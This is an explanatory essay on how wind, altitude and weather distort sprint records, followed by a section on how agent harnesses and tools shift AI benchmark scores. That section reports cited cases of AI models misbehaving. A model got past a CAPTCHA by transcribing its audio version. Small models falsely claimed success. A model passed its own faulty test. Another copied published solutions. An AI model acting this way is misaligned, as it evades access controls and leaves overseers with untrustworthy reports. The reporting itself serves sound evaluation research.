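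Reduced drag also can't easily explain a gain of 0.19 seconds from altitude. Mexico City's thinner air removes about 25% of the drag and a legal wind removes 36%, so the gain from altitude should be about 0.7 times the gain from the wind. Mureika's model has that ratio, and so does an older model by Dapena and Feltner with smaller gains. Assuming a bigger drag area raises both gains together, so 0.19 seconds from altitude would imply about 0.27 from a legal wind, far more than anything in the race results. The shortage of oxygen doesn't explain the gain either, since it should slow runners slightly.

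| Estimate for elite men, 100 m | Method | Gain from a +2.0 m/s wind (s) | Gain from 2,250 m of altitude (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dapena and Feltner | Force model | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Mureika | Force model | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| Hollings and colleagues | Results, 2000–2009 | 0.08 | 0.10 (scaled by Linthorne) |
| Linthorne | Results, 13 Olympic Games | 0.10 (from his 1994 study) | 0.19 |

Three models that track the runner's energy supply instead of the forces come close to Linthorne's figure, predicting gains of 0.16 to 0.18 seconds in Mexico City. Linthorne still advises caution about all such models, because researchers know the drag area only to within about 20%.

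I think the true gain is probably nearer 0.10 seconds than 0.19, but the evidence doesn't settle it. The uncertainty is large by the standards of sprinting. Jim Hines won the 1968 Olympic 100 m final in 9.95 seconds with a wind of +0.3 m/s. His time in still air at sea level would be 10.03 by Mureika's correction and about 10.16 by Linthorne's estimate.

If Linthorne is right, Mexico City's altitude helps a sprinter nearly twice as much as the strongest legal wind, and it does so in every race, with no rule limiting it. Even if the altitude is worth only 0.10 seconds, it helps as much as that wind. He estimates that an altitude of about 1,000 metres is worth 0.10 seconds, and suggests it as a possible limit for records. This estimate is less certain than the one for Mexico City, because he had no data from Games at 1,000 metres and took the shape of the curve between sea level and 2,250 metres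 from one of the energy models.

Wind and altitude can both help an athlete in the same race, but their combined gain is less than the sum of their separate gains. In Mureika's calculations, a legal wind saves a 10-second runner 0.10 seconds at sea level. At 2,000 metres, where there is less drag for the wind to remove, it saves only about 0.08 seconds on top of the gain from altitude, for a total of 0.15 seconds.

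### The 200 metres

Altitude matters more in the 200 metres than in the 100 metres. For a 20-second runner with no wind, Mureika's model gives a gain of 0.10 seconds at an altitude of 1,000 metres, about as much as a legal-limit wind gives over 100 metres. At 2,000 metres the gain is 0.20 seconds. Thin air helps throughout the race, but a wind of +2.0 m/s along the straight gives a gain of only 0.12 seconds at sea level, because the runner starts the bend facing partly into it.

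Pietro Mennea of Italy set a world record of 19.72 in Mexico City in September 1979, with a wind of +1.8. Mureika estimates that wind and altitude together saved him 0.31 seconds, which makes the still-air equivalent 20.03. Mennea ran 20.01 in Rome the following August, at low altitude and with a wind reading of zero, which is a good check on the estimate.

Mennea's record lasted until 1996. Carl Lewis ran 19.75 in Indianapolis in 1983 and 19.80 in Los Angeles in 1984, the second into a headwind of 0.9 m/s. Mureika corrects these to 19.86 and 19.75, which are clearly better than Mennea's corrected time, although neither run was a record.

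These corrections are less certain than those for the 100 metres, partly because nobody measures the wind on the bend. Published estimates of the altitude effect also vary, from 0.03 to 0.10 seconds per 1,000 metres according to a later paper by Mureika, whose own figure is at the top of the range. He proposed that the governing body reconsider the status of 200-metre marks strongly assisted by legal winds and altitude, but the case for this is weaker if the lower estimates are right. Mennea's time in Rome supports the higher estimates, but it is a single race from a different season.

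### Temperature and air pressure

A stadium's altitude is only a rough guide to its air density, which also falls with higher temperature, lower barometric pressure and, slightly, higher humidity. *The Effects of Temperature, Humidity and Barometric Pressure on Short Sprint Race Times* adds these three factors to Mureika's model.

Temperature affects sprint times more than humidity or air pressure does. Warming the air from 15 to 35 °C improves a 100-metre time in still air by 0.023 seconds, or about a hundredth for every 10 degrees. Realistic changes in humidity, or in air pressure at one stadium, each change it by less than 0.01 seconds. A time can be almost 0.03 seconds faster on a hot, humid day with low pressure than on a cold, dry one with high pressure, which is about the margin of Masai Russell's hurdles record.

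An earlier conference abstract, Mureika's *The Effects of Temperature, Pressure, and Humidity Variations on 100 Meter Sprint Performances*, gives a larger figure of 0.1 seconds or more between extremes, but it compares air pressures of 85 and 105 kilopascals. Pressure at a single stadium normally stays within about 1 kilopascal of its average, so most of that range is due to altitude.

The effects are larger in the 200 metres. Mureika finds a difference of 0.065 seconds between 15 and 35 °C, and of up to about 0.1 seconds between the best and worst weather at one stadium.

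Mureika applies this to the 19.32 seconds that Michael Johnson of the United States ran at the Atlanta Olympics on 1 August 1996. The temperature at the track surface that evening was 34.7 °C and the humidity was 67%. The stadium stands at only about 315 metres, so the time gets no altitude label, but Mureika calculates that the air was as thin as it would be at 1,175 metres in a standard atmosphere. Johnson's still-air equivalent rises from 19.38 to 19.42 seconds when Mureika allows for the weather.

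## What a single wind gauge misses

All these corrections use the official wind reading, which comes from one gauge beside the straight. That reading doesn't show whether the wind differed at the start or in the outside lanes, whether it gusted, or how strongly it blew across the track.

### One point on a 100-metre straight

In a study published in 2000, Linthorne tested how well a single gauge represents the wind on the straight. He compared simultaneous readings from a gauge in the official position and a second gauge on the track. The second gauge stood 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 metres from the start, either between lanes 2 and 3 or between lanes 6 and 7.

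Lanes made no significant difference, so the runners in a 100-metre race seem to share much the same wind. Position along the track mattered more, because the shape of the stadium gave the gauge at 90 metres more shelter from headwinds and the gauge at 10 metres more shelter from tailwinds. The official reading and the second one often differed by far more than 0.1 m/s, the precision of official records. Mureika cites Linthorne's error as ±0.7 m/s, but the published study gives ±0.9 m/s for the 100 metres.

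With an error of 0.9 m/s, a reading of +2.0 could mean an actual wind anywhere from +1.1 to +2.9. Kenny Bednarek's 9.72 in Los Angeles, with a reading of +2.4, may have been within the +2.0 limit, and some records with readings just under the limit may have exceeded it.

Near the wind limit, an error of 0.9 m/s in the gauge reading changes a corrected time by about 0.04 seconds, which weakens comparisons between races. After correction for wind, Maurice Greene's 9.79 was 0.05 seconds better than Asafa Powell's 9.77, but the errors in the two readings could together account for that gap.

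### The bend in the 200 metres

In a 200-metre race, the gauge starts only when the first runner enters the straight, so it misses the bend, which is more than half the distance. A wind from the runners' left on the home straight blows across the infield, so it is behind them for much of the bend. MileSplit's *Track and Field 101* notes that such a wind can push the runners considerably but barely register on the gauge. It gives a possible example from April 2026, when the Australian teenager Gout Gout ran 19.67 with a reading of +1.7. People at the stadium described the wind as swirling, so he may have had a stronger tailwind on the bend than on the straight.

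Mureika analyzes an older race, in which Leroy Burrell of the United States ran 19.61 in College Station, Texas, in 1990 with a wind reading of +4.0. If the wind blew straight down the track, his time is equivalent to 19.83 in still air. Burrell's best legal time at low altitude was 20.12 into a slight headwind, which corrects to 20.06, so he would have improved by 0.23 seconds.

But a wind of 5.2 m/s at 40 degrees to the straight gives the same reading, because 5.2 × cos 40° is 4.0. If it came from the left, Burrell had a tailwind of about 3.3 m/s halfway round the bend, where a wind parallel to the straight would have given him no help. Mureika estimates that such a wind could have saved him up to 0.4 seconds. Adding the full 0.4 seconds back gives a time of about 20.01, much closer to Burrell's other times.

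Mureika chose this wind because it makes the result look normal, and nobody recorded the actual direction. Burrell may have had an exceptional day. The example shows only that the same gauge reading could have come from two very different races.

Mureika estimates that 200-metre races with the same wind reading can differ by up to 0.3 seconds at low altitude and by more than 0.6 seconds at high altitude, depending on the wind on the bend. He called these results preliminary. The high-altitude figure is puzzling because thinner air should reduce the effect of wind, so it may include some of the gain from altitude itself. In his later paper, *Modeling Wind and Altitude Effects in the 200 Meter Sprint* (2003), he reports that crosswinds can improve a time by over 0.5 seconds.

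Quinn (2003), in *The Effects of Wind and Altitude in the 200-m Sprint*, used a different model and also found a spread of about half a second. The table gives his estimates for men, averaged over eight lanes. The official reading is +2.0 in every row.

| Wind direction | Actual wind speed (m/s) | Effect on a man's 200 m time |
|---|---|---|
| 70° to the straight, from the right | 5.85 | 0.16 s slower |
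| 50° to the straight, from the right | 3.13 | None |
| 30° to the straight, from the right | 2.31 | 0.06 s faster |
| Straight down the track | 2.00 | 0.11 s faster |
| 30° to the straight, from the left | 2.31 | 0.16 s faster |
| 53° to the straight, from the left | 3.34 | 0.22 s faster |
| 70° to the straight, from the left | 5.85 | 0.33 s faster |

The gauge can even show a headwind when the runner had a tailwind over the race as a whole. In Quinn's model, a wind at 75 degrees to the straight can give a reading of −2.0 m/s while the runner has an average tailwind of 2.0 m/s over the 200 metres. The world rankings would add 12 points to that athlete's score for running into a headwind.

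The wind's effect also depends on the lane. In Quinn's model, a wind of 2.0 m/s straight down the track saves a man in lane 1 0.099 seconds and a man in lane 8 0.126 seconds, because runners in the outer lanes start further round the bend and spend less time facing into the wind. The finishing order is therefore slightly less fair than in the 100 metres, where everyone runs in the same direction throughout.

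Quinn calculates that for 22% of wind directions, a runner with a reading of +2.0 faces a headwind on average. That figure exaggerates the problem because it treats all directions as equally likely, and a wind at 85 degrees to the straight would have to be a gale of 23 m/s to produce a reading of +2.0. But the 5.85 m/s wind in the table is an ordinary breeze, so the half-second spread doesn't depend on unusual weather.

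All these figures come from models. In a 2003 comment on a model of hurdles races, Linthorne wrote that a model does well if it predicts the effects of wind and altitude to within a factor of about two. Testing the 200-metre models properly would require wind readings from the bend, which officials don't take.

### Griffith-Joyner's 10.49

The most disputed wind reading in sprinting comes from the 100 metres, even though the race has no bend. On 16 July 1988, Florence Griffith-Joyner ran 10.49 in a quarter-final at the US Olympic trials in Indianapolis, when the world record was 10.76. The Los Angeles Times' *Griffith-Joyner's Times Sunday Make Record Look Better* (1988) noted that no woman had ever improved the record by more than a tenth of a second.

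It was a very windy day, but the reading for her race was 0.0. The triple jump, held at the same time on a runway parallel to the track, had its own gauge. Sully collects the other readings from that afternoon in *The Wind Read Zero*, an oral history of the race.

| Event | Wind reading (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Men's 100 m semi-finals, about 40 minutes earlier | +2.6 and +4.9 |
| Triple jump, just before her race | +4.3 |
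| **Women's 100 m, first quarter-final (Griffith-Joyner)** | **0.0** |
| Triple jump, just after her race | +2.9 |
| Women's 100 m, second quarter-final | 0.0 |
| Women's 100 m, third quarter-final | +5.0 |
| Men's 100 m final, less than 50 minutes later | +5.2 |

Omega, which ran the timing, defended the reading. Its gauge measured wind direction with a vane and speed with rotating cups. Peter Hürzeler, who led the Omega team, says the wind blew at 93 degrees to the track, almost directly across it. Mike Takaha, who worked in the press box, saw the data and remembers a wind of around 5 m/s. He found the explanation convincing, partly because the next race also had a reading of zero.

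Two zeros in a row make the crosswind explanation less likely, though. For a steady wind of 5 m/s to give a reading of exactly 0.0, its direction has to fall within a range of about one degree. The remembered figures of 5 m/s and 93 degrees would give −0.2 or +0.3, depending on which end of the track the angle is measured from. This mismatch is not decisive, because the figures were recalled decades later and the wind's direction varied during the race. But a swirling wind would have had to average almost exactly zero along the track in two consecutive races, and then +5.0 in the third.

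Some visual evidence suggests a crosswind. Dan O'Brien, a local television reporter, had a close-up of the start in which Griffith-Joyner's hair was blowing sideways. That shows the wind only at one end of the track when the gun went off. Other witnesses remember the stadium's flags blowing hard along the straight.

Supporters of the record also point to the next day, when Griffith-Joyner ran 10.70 and 10.61 with legal winds. Both times beat the old record, so she was capable of breaking it, but they don't show that she ran 10.49 without help.

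According to *Flo Jo*, a 1994 magazine item, the first two quarter-finals in Indianapolis were the only results that did not fit Linthorne's formula for the effect of wind. In a 1995 report for the IAAF, which Sully quotes, Linthorne concluded that the readings should have been between +5.0 and +7.0 for Griffith-Joyner's race and between +3.0 and +4.0 for the next. He blamed a technical fault in the gauge system and rejected the crosswind theory. He wrote that the official record should be Griffith-Joyner's 10.61 from the final.

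The other runners' times support Linthorne's proposal that the quarter-final had a strong tailwind. The statistician Richard Hymans found that the five qualifiers behind Griffith-Joyner averaged 11.08 in that race but 11.39 in the next round, when tailwinds were about 1.4 m/s. Mureika's correction formula implies that the same women would have averaged about 11.49 in still air and about 11.2 with the tailwind Linthorne proposes. The still-air prediction is about 0.4 seconds too slow, while the tailwind prediction is too slow by only about 0.1.

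If Linthorne is right about the wind, the formula converts Griffith-Joyner's 10.49 to between 10.73 and 10.78 in still air. Her 10.61 in the final, run with a wind of +1.2 m/s, converts to 10.69, so the final would probably be her best run of the weekend.

No one knows what went wrong with the gauge. Hymans mentions reports that it sometimes needed two or three races to warm up, which would fit two readings of zero followed by +5.0. That explanation fits less well with the normal readings from the men's semi-finals 40 minutes earlier. Hürzeler says his team always tested the system half an hour before a meeting, and Takaha says it passed a test afterwards.

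Bob Hersh, who chaired the US federation's records committee, asked Omega to check the reading and accepted its answer. He told the Los Angeles Times that he couldn't refuse a record because of what he thought an athlete was capable of. That principle is reasonable, since officials would otherwise have to reject any performance that seemed too good. But Hersh left the decision to the company whose equipment was in doubt, even though a second gauge nearby was giving very different readings.

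The IAAF ratified the 10.49, and it is still the world record. The Association of Track and Field Statisticians accepts it but has noted since 1997 that it was "probably strongly wind-assisted". The magazine *Track and Field News* lists 10.61 instead. In September 2026 Melissa Jefferson-Wooden won in Budapest in 10.62, the fastest time of the year to that point (Pells, 2026, *Jefferson-Wooden, Bednarek capture Ultimate wins and could have $300,000 weekends*).

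Annulling Griffith-Joyner's 10.49 would have been easier in 1995, when she would still have held the record with her 10.61. Elaine Thompson-Herah of Jamaica ran 10.54 in August 2021. Around the Rings' *You can't change history* (2022) reports that Garth Gayle, the president of Jamaica's athletics federation, wanted the 10.49 annulled and the record given to Thompson-Herah. Gwen Torrence, who won the third quarter-final in 1988, called the zero reading "questionable" but thought the record should stand.

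### Faulty readings and missing measurements

If Linthorne is right, the wind was measured for the 10.49, as the rules required, but the equipment gave the wrong number. People can also cause a wrong reading. Rose (2009), in *Sprinters set records running like the wind, but not with it*, reports that a coach or teammate occasionally tries to block the wind by stepping in front of the gauge.

Burrell's 19.61 shows the effect of a missing measurement. The gauge may have worked perfectly, but the rules don't require anyone to measure the wind on the bend. Better calibration would not help, and no later investigation can recover the wind speed there.

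A missing measurement is harder to notice than a faulty one, which often conflicts with other evidence, such as the triple jump readings in Indianapolis. The results sheet for a 200-metre race looks complete because it has a wind reading, and ratification checks only confirm that officials took the measurements the rules require.

It isn't always clear whether a gauge misread the wind or read it correctly at only one point. Hürzeler has also suggested that Griffith-Joyner had a tailwind after the start and again later in the race, with a lull around the gauge at 50 metres. If so, the 0.0 reading was accurate there, but no one measured the wind elsewhere on the straight.

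### Proposals for more gauges

Mureika proposed a second gauge at the top of the bend for the 200 metres. Quinn considered two gauges the minimum, one on the bend and one on the straight, and would ideally have a series along both sides of the track.

Omega tried two gauges at the German championships soon after the Indianapolis race, one on each side of the straight. Hürzeler remembers readings of +1.3 on one side and −0.7 on the other, and similar readings when his team measured again. That difference is larger than Linthorne's study would suggest, perhaps because one gauge stood close to the stands. Hürzeler then had long discussions with the international federation, but says he could not offer a way to measure the wind correctly from start to finish.

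Despite these proposals, the rules still specify a single gauge. Part of the difficulty is that a limit has to be applied to a single number, so if two gauges give +2.4 and +1.2, somebody has to decide whether to use the average, the higher reading or the one nearer the runner. O'Brien also objects that if a record required eight gauges along the straight, no existing record would qualify.

Neither objection prevents officials from publishing extra readings next to the official one. The limit could still apply to the usual gauge, and old records would keep their status. Reporting crosswinds might not need more equipment, since the timing company FinishLynx already sells an ultrasonic gauge that measures wind direction as well as speed. A gauge on the bend would cost more, but readers could then see whether a fast 200 metres had a tailwind for the whole race or only for the part officials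 now measure.

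## How far the harness and tools move an AI score

Changing the harness while keeping the model and tasks the same can leave an AI model's score unchanged or move it by nearly 48 percentage points. By contrast, estimates of how much time a legal tailwind saves an elite sprinter over 100 metres differ by only a few hundredths of a second. Studies of harnesses disagree partly because researchers tested different things in different ways. But some of the variation is real, because a harness that helps one model can hinder another.

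### What each part of a harness does

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide the harness into six parts:

- an observation interface, which turns screens, files and error messages into something the model can read
- a context manager, which decides what goes into the prompt at each step
- a control loop, which decides when to call the model again, retry or stop
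- an action interface, which carries out the model's requests through tools
- a store for files, notes and the history of the run
- a checking layer, which tests the work and limits what the model may do

Any of these can decide whether a run succeeds. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four general-purpose harnesses, plus Claude and GPT in their makers' own coding harnesses. They then compared runs of the same model on the same task in different harnesses to see where the runs diverged.

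One task was to move a text box in an image. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote a script for the image editor GIMP without a command to quit, so GIMP waited indefinitely. The model made this mistake in two harnesses. Pi, a deliberately small harness, sets no time limit on commands, so the model received nothing more before the 40-minute deadline and the run scored zero. The other harness, openJiuwen, stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the missing quit command, checked the image and passed after 11 minutes. Luck also helped, because the stuck command had already saved the image.

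In a third harness, OpenHands, Kimi also kept calling the file-editing tool without supplying the new text. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failures. That rule ended 55 runs in the study, 48 of them because of this mistake, and nearly all of those scored zero. openJiuwen has separate tools for writing and editing files, and Kimi did not make this mistake there.

What a harness keeps in memory can affect the score when a reply reaches its maximum length before the model has finished. Pi ends the run at that point, while openJiuwen keeps the unfinished reasoning and prompts the model to continue. openJiuwen did this in 100 runs, 48 of which later earned at least some credit.

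A single line that the harness adds to the prompt can change a score. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out of a website, and stopped to ask the user to solve it. In two harnesses, Pi and DeepSeek Harness, the run then ended with a score of zero. A third, openJiuwen, automatically sent a message telling the model to continue working on the task. After the second such message, Astra installed speech recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA and completed the task. Li and colleagues point out that a company might prefer the model to stop and ask the user, even though doing so scored zero.

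Small models often stop too early and report success when the file they had to produce doesn't exist. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness that inspects the files and rejects false claims of completion by models small enough to run on a laptop. Switching off five of its six completion checks lowered the average score by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.064 to 0.246. Putting the same instructions in the prompt did not close the gap.

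Prompting a model to check its work is less effective than checking the work directly. openJiuwen prompts the model to go over every requirement before it finishes, but this did not decide the outcome in any of the matched runs that Li and colleagues read. In one of them, Kimi checked a simulated games console against its own faulty test and reported a perfect picture, although 123 of the 61,440 pixels were wrong.

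In an extreme case, the harness completes nearly all of the task. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines ComtradeBench, which tests whether an AI can download trade records page by page from an unreliable service and remove the duplicates. The original harness handled the service failures, paging, duplicates and submission. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a fixed script with no AI model scored 96.8.

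The researchers then gave those jobs back to the models and compared the submitted records with the correct ones. On one task, seven models had all scored a perfect 1 in the original harness. Without its help, four stayed at 1, GPT-4o fell to 0.4 and two fell to 0.

### Studies that find large effects

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that, for models of similar strength on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model. One of their examples comes from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real software projects. According to Morph leaderboard figures they cite, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The six leading models ranged only from 41.0% to 45.9% in SEAL, so changing the harness raised Opus's score by about twice the gap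 between first and sixth place.

The largest score differences come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models through the same harnesses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of 50 programming tasks in a harness designed for programming and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and OpenAI's o4-mini fell by nearly 48 points.

Public harnesses come from different teams and differ in many ways, so these figures can't show which part made the difference. The same researchers therefore built three harnesses of their own and ran three models in each on 100 programming tasks, twice per task. The first had no retries, checks or history compression. The second added retries and history compression, and the third added checks and the ability to return to an earlier state.

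Moving from the first harness to the third raised GLM-5.1's score from 52.5% to 65.5%, and the scores of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by 8.5 points each. Within any one harness, the three models were at most 5 points apart. The researchers compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses and found that the order changed in six of the nine comparisons. Three of those six changes depend on a lead of half a point, which is one task in one of the two runs.

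Starace (2026) published the hypotheses for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* before collecting any data. The study ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of general questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The biggest gap between harnesses was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure leaves out attempts spoiled by a software defect, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 on the same questions was 6 points.

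*DeltaScience* (2026) uses scientific problems to compare the effect of changing the harness with that of changing the model. Moving the model HY4 from one harness to another added 11.0 points. Replacing a weaker model with HY4 in the same harness added 5.1 points in one comparison and 6.0 in another.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also ran three models in the four harnesses that come with tau-bench, which simulates customer service. Each figure below is the share of the same 15 shop tasks that a model completed.

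| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's score varies by 0.267, or four tasks, between harnesses. But when the researchers reran Sonnet in the tool-calling harness with nothing changed, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. So chance alone moved a score by 0.133, half the largest difference between harnesses. The individual gaps in the table mean little, but ReAct came last for all three models, which is harder to explain by chance.

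### Studies that find small effects

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three widely used harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of them, depending on the harness, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%. Switching harnesses changed a model's score by 0 to 8 points.

But the harnesses differed widely in cost. Model providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. With Qwen, the Goose harness used about 28,000 tokens for each task solved and OpenCode used about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. Some of that gap may come from differences in how the harnesses count tokens. OpenCode's runs also contained about ten times as many turns in which the model neither changed a file nor issued a new command, and each of those turns sent the whole history back to the model.

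The harnesses also failed in different ways, and the pattern was similar for both models. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. Someone choosing a coding assistant may care more about how it fails than about a few points of accuracy.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks of a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro.

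| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The harness made almost no difference to the scores of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, but it moved Inkling's score by 7.5 points. Overall, the task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run passed or failed, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Another 0.4% came from particular pairings of model and harness, and the remaining 65% was run-to-run variation.

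Two broader comparisons also find that the model affects the score more than the harness does. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, the best and worst models are 0.451 apart on the score scale after adjusting for benchmark difficulty, while the best and worst harnesses are 0.087 apart.

*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) uses results from 166 coding systems to estimate each system's ability, and attributes 53% of the variance in ability to the model, 38% to the harness and 9% to the particular pairing of the two. The paper calls the harness figure hard to trust, because when a harness has run with only one model, its effect can't be separated from the model's. Among systems where every model ran in at least two harnesses and every harness ran with at least two models, the shares are 81%, 14% and 5%, though the harness share could still be anywhere from 2% to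 39%.

### Why the findings differ

The table lists the studies that ran several models in several harnesses, and the largest score gap each study found between two harnesses for the same model.

| Study | Models × harnesses | Tasks | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | 5 × 3 | 86 | 28 |
| Li and colleagues | 5 × 4 | 63 | 27 |
| Zhang, Motaali and colleagues | 3 × 4 | 15 | 27 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 100 | 13 |
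| Vats and Golev | 2 × 3 | 50 | 8 |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 642 | 7.5 |

The measured effect depends heavily on which harnesses the researchers chose. Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately made their first harness bare, which left plenty of room for improvement. Vats and Golev compared three finished products and gave them largely the same instructions, so the instructions, one of the main ways harnesses differ, hardly varied.

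A score also depends on the adapter, the code that connects the harness to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one, so a low score may reflect an incomplete adapter.

The choice of models matters in the same way. If the models are close in strength, as in the tests by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, almost any harness effect will look large compared with the differences between them. If a study includes both strong and weak models, the model will seem to matter most. Claims such as "the harness matters more than the model" are true only of the models and harnesses compared.

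Easy benchmarks hide the effect of a harness, because a model that already solves 96% of the tasks has little room to improve. Dan and colleagues also report results on the 51 hardest tasks in their set, of which Inkling solved 21 in Pi, 29 in mini-swe-agent and 32 in OpenCode. That is a range of 22 percentage points, compared with 7.5 on the full set. Kimi's range grew from 1.7 points to 8, and GLM's from about 1 point to 2.

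Small samples can exaggerate the harness's effect. With 15 tasks, each task is worth nearly 7 points, and a researcher who reports the gap between the best and worst of four scores is partly selecting the luckiest and unluckiest runs. Small samples can also miss a real effect. The 8-point gap that Vats and Golev found, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 18 points.

The percentages of variance are easy to misread. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the harness accounts for 0.3% of all the variation in single pass-or-fail results, but most of that variation comes from the tasks and from chance. Averaged over the three models, the best harness solved 95.2% of tasks and the worst 92.2%. This 3-point gap corresponds to 0.3% of the variance, and the 8.5-point gap between the best and worst models corresponds to 2.7%.

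The SWE-Bench Pro V2 figures are easier to compare with those in *Model or Scaffold?* if we leave out the variance from tasks and repeated runs. About 80% of the remaining variance comes from the model, 9% from the harness and 11% from the pairing of the two. *Model or Scaffold?* found similar shares of 81%, 14% and 5% among the well-connected coding systems, although the two studies measure variance on different scales. The 0.3% and the 14% therefore largely agree, even though they seem to conflict.

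On coding tasks, switching between well-made harnesses probably changes a typical model's score by a few points. Gaps of 20 points or more occur mostly when a harness lacks something the model needs or was designed for a different kind of work.

### When a harness helps one model and hurts another

Unlike a tailwind, which helps every runner in a race, a harness doesn't help every model. The table gives results from Li and colleagues on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

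| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | 11.1% |
| DSH | 34.9% | 52.4% | 17.5% |
| Pi | 30.2% | 60.3% | 11.1% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | 28.6% |
| Claude Code | 49.2% | – | – |
| Codex (OpenAI) | – | 55.6% | – |

Moving from OpenHands to Pi lowers Claude's score by 27 points and raises GPT's by 11. Claude leads GPT by 8 points in OpenHands but trails by 30 in Pi. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the harness depends on the model.

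Claude leads by only five tasks in OpenHands. The researchers counted one run per task and did not measure how much scores vary between runs, so a repeat might erase that lead. GPT's 19-task lead in Pi is much harder to explain by chance. The evidence that the harness changes the gap between the two models is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reverses their order.

The matched runs suggest that GPT can manage without a harness that sets time limits, because it sets its own on more than half of its commands in Pi. They also suggest that Kimi benefits from openJiuwen's time limits and separate editing tools. Kimi got its best score with openJiuwen on all three benchmarks in the study. For each of the other four models, the best harness varied by benchmark.

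A company's own harness isn't always the best one for its model. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of the three benchmarks, but Codex never did so for GPT.

Starace predicted that stronger models would need less help from the harness but found no such pattern. On the harder GAIA questions, the most capable Claude model gained the most from a structured harness, while GPT-5.5 was barely affected. Small models, however, clearly do need help. Google's Gemma model with about two billion parameters scored 0.821 in the Mingbird harness and 0.271 in the best of the three rival harnesses that Wang and Huang tested.

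*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harnesses agree about which models are best, using about 30,000 runs from the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Its measure compares two randomly chosen harnesses and ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

Agreement ranged from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing the results of scientific papers. The estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two harnesses, but these two intervals don't overlap, so agreement almost certainly differs between the two benchmarks.

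The same data can rank complete systems, each a fixed pair of model and harness, with a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994, but the reliability is only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models alone. A leaderboard that reliably shows which system works best can therefore be a poor guide to which model is best.

Adding tasks doesn't solve this problem. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark approaches

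M / (M + P/n)

where M is the variance between models, P is the variance due to particular pairings of model and harness, and n is the number of harnesses. If M and P are equal, the ceiling is 0.5 with one harness and 0.8 with four. Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and Hardy and colleagues calculate that an infinite number would raise its reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. More harnesses would help far more, much as a second wind gauge on the bend would reveal something that no number of extra races with the usual gauge could.

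### Scores with and without tools

AI companies often publish two scores for the same exam, one with tools such as web search or code execution and one without. The score without tools reflects what the model can recall and work out unaided. The score with tools also reflects how well the model searches and programs, and how good the search engine is. The gap between the scores shows how much the tools help that model on those questions. A large gap may mean that the model is good at research or that it has less knowledge to begin with.

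Web search can also change what a test measures. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the original SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. On the other 114, the test had measured its ability to find a published solution rather than its ability to repair software.

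Adding a tool without changing the rest of the harness can have a modest effect on a score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a case in which WarpGrep, a helper agent that searches code, raised SWE-bench Pro scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points. That was still enough to change which of Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax 2.5 ranked higher.

Adding tools can also lower a score. In another cited case, the software company Vercel cut its agent's tools from 15 to 2, and the success rate rose from 80% to 100%. A model with many tools has more descriptions to read and more chances to pick the wrong tool. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3% with Pi's four tools and 52.4% with DSH's 26. Pi also cost less than a quarter as much per task, but the two harnesses differ in more than their number of tools.

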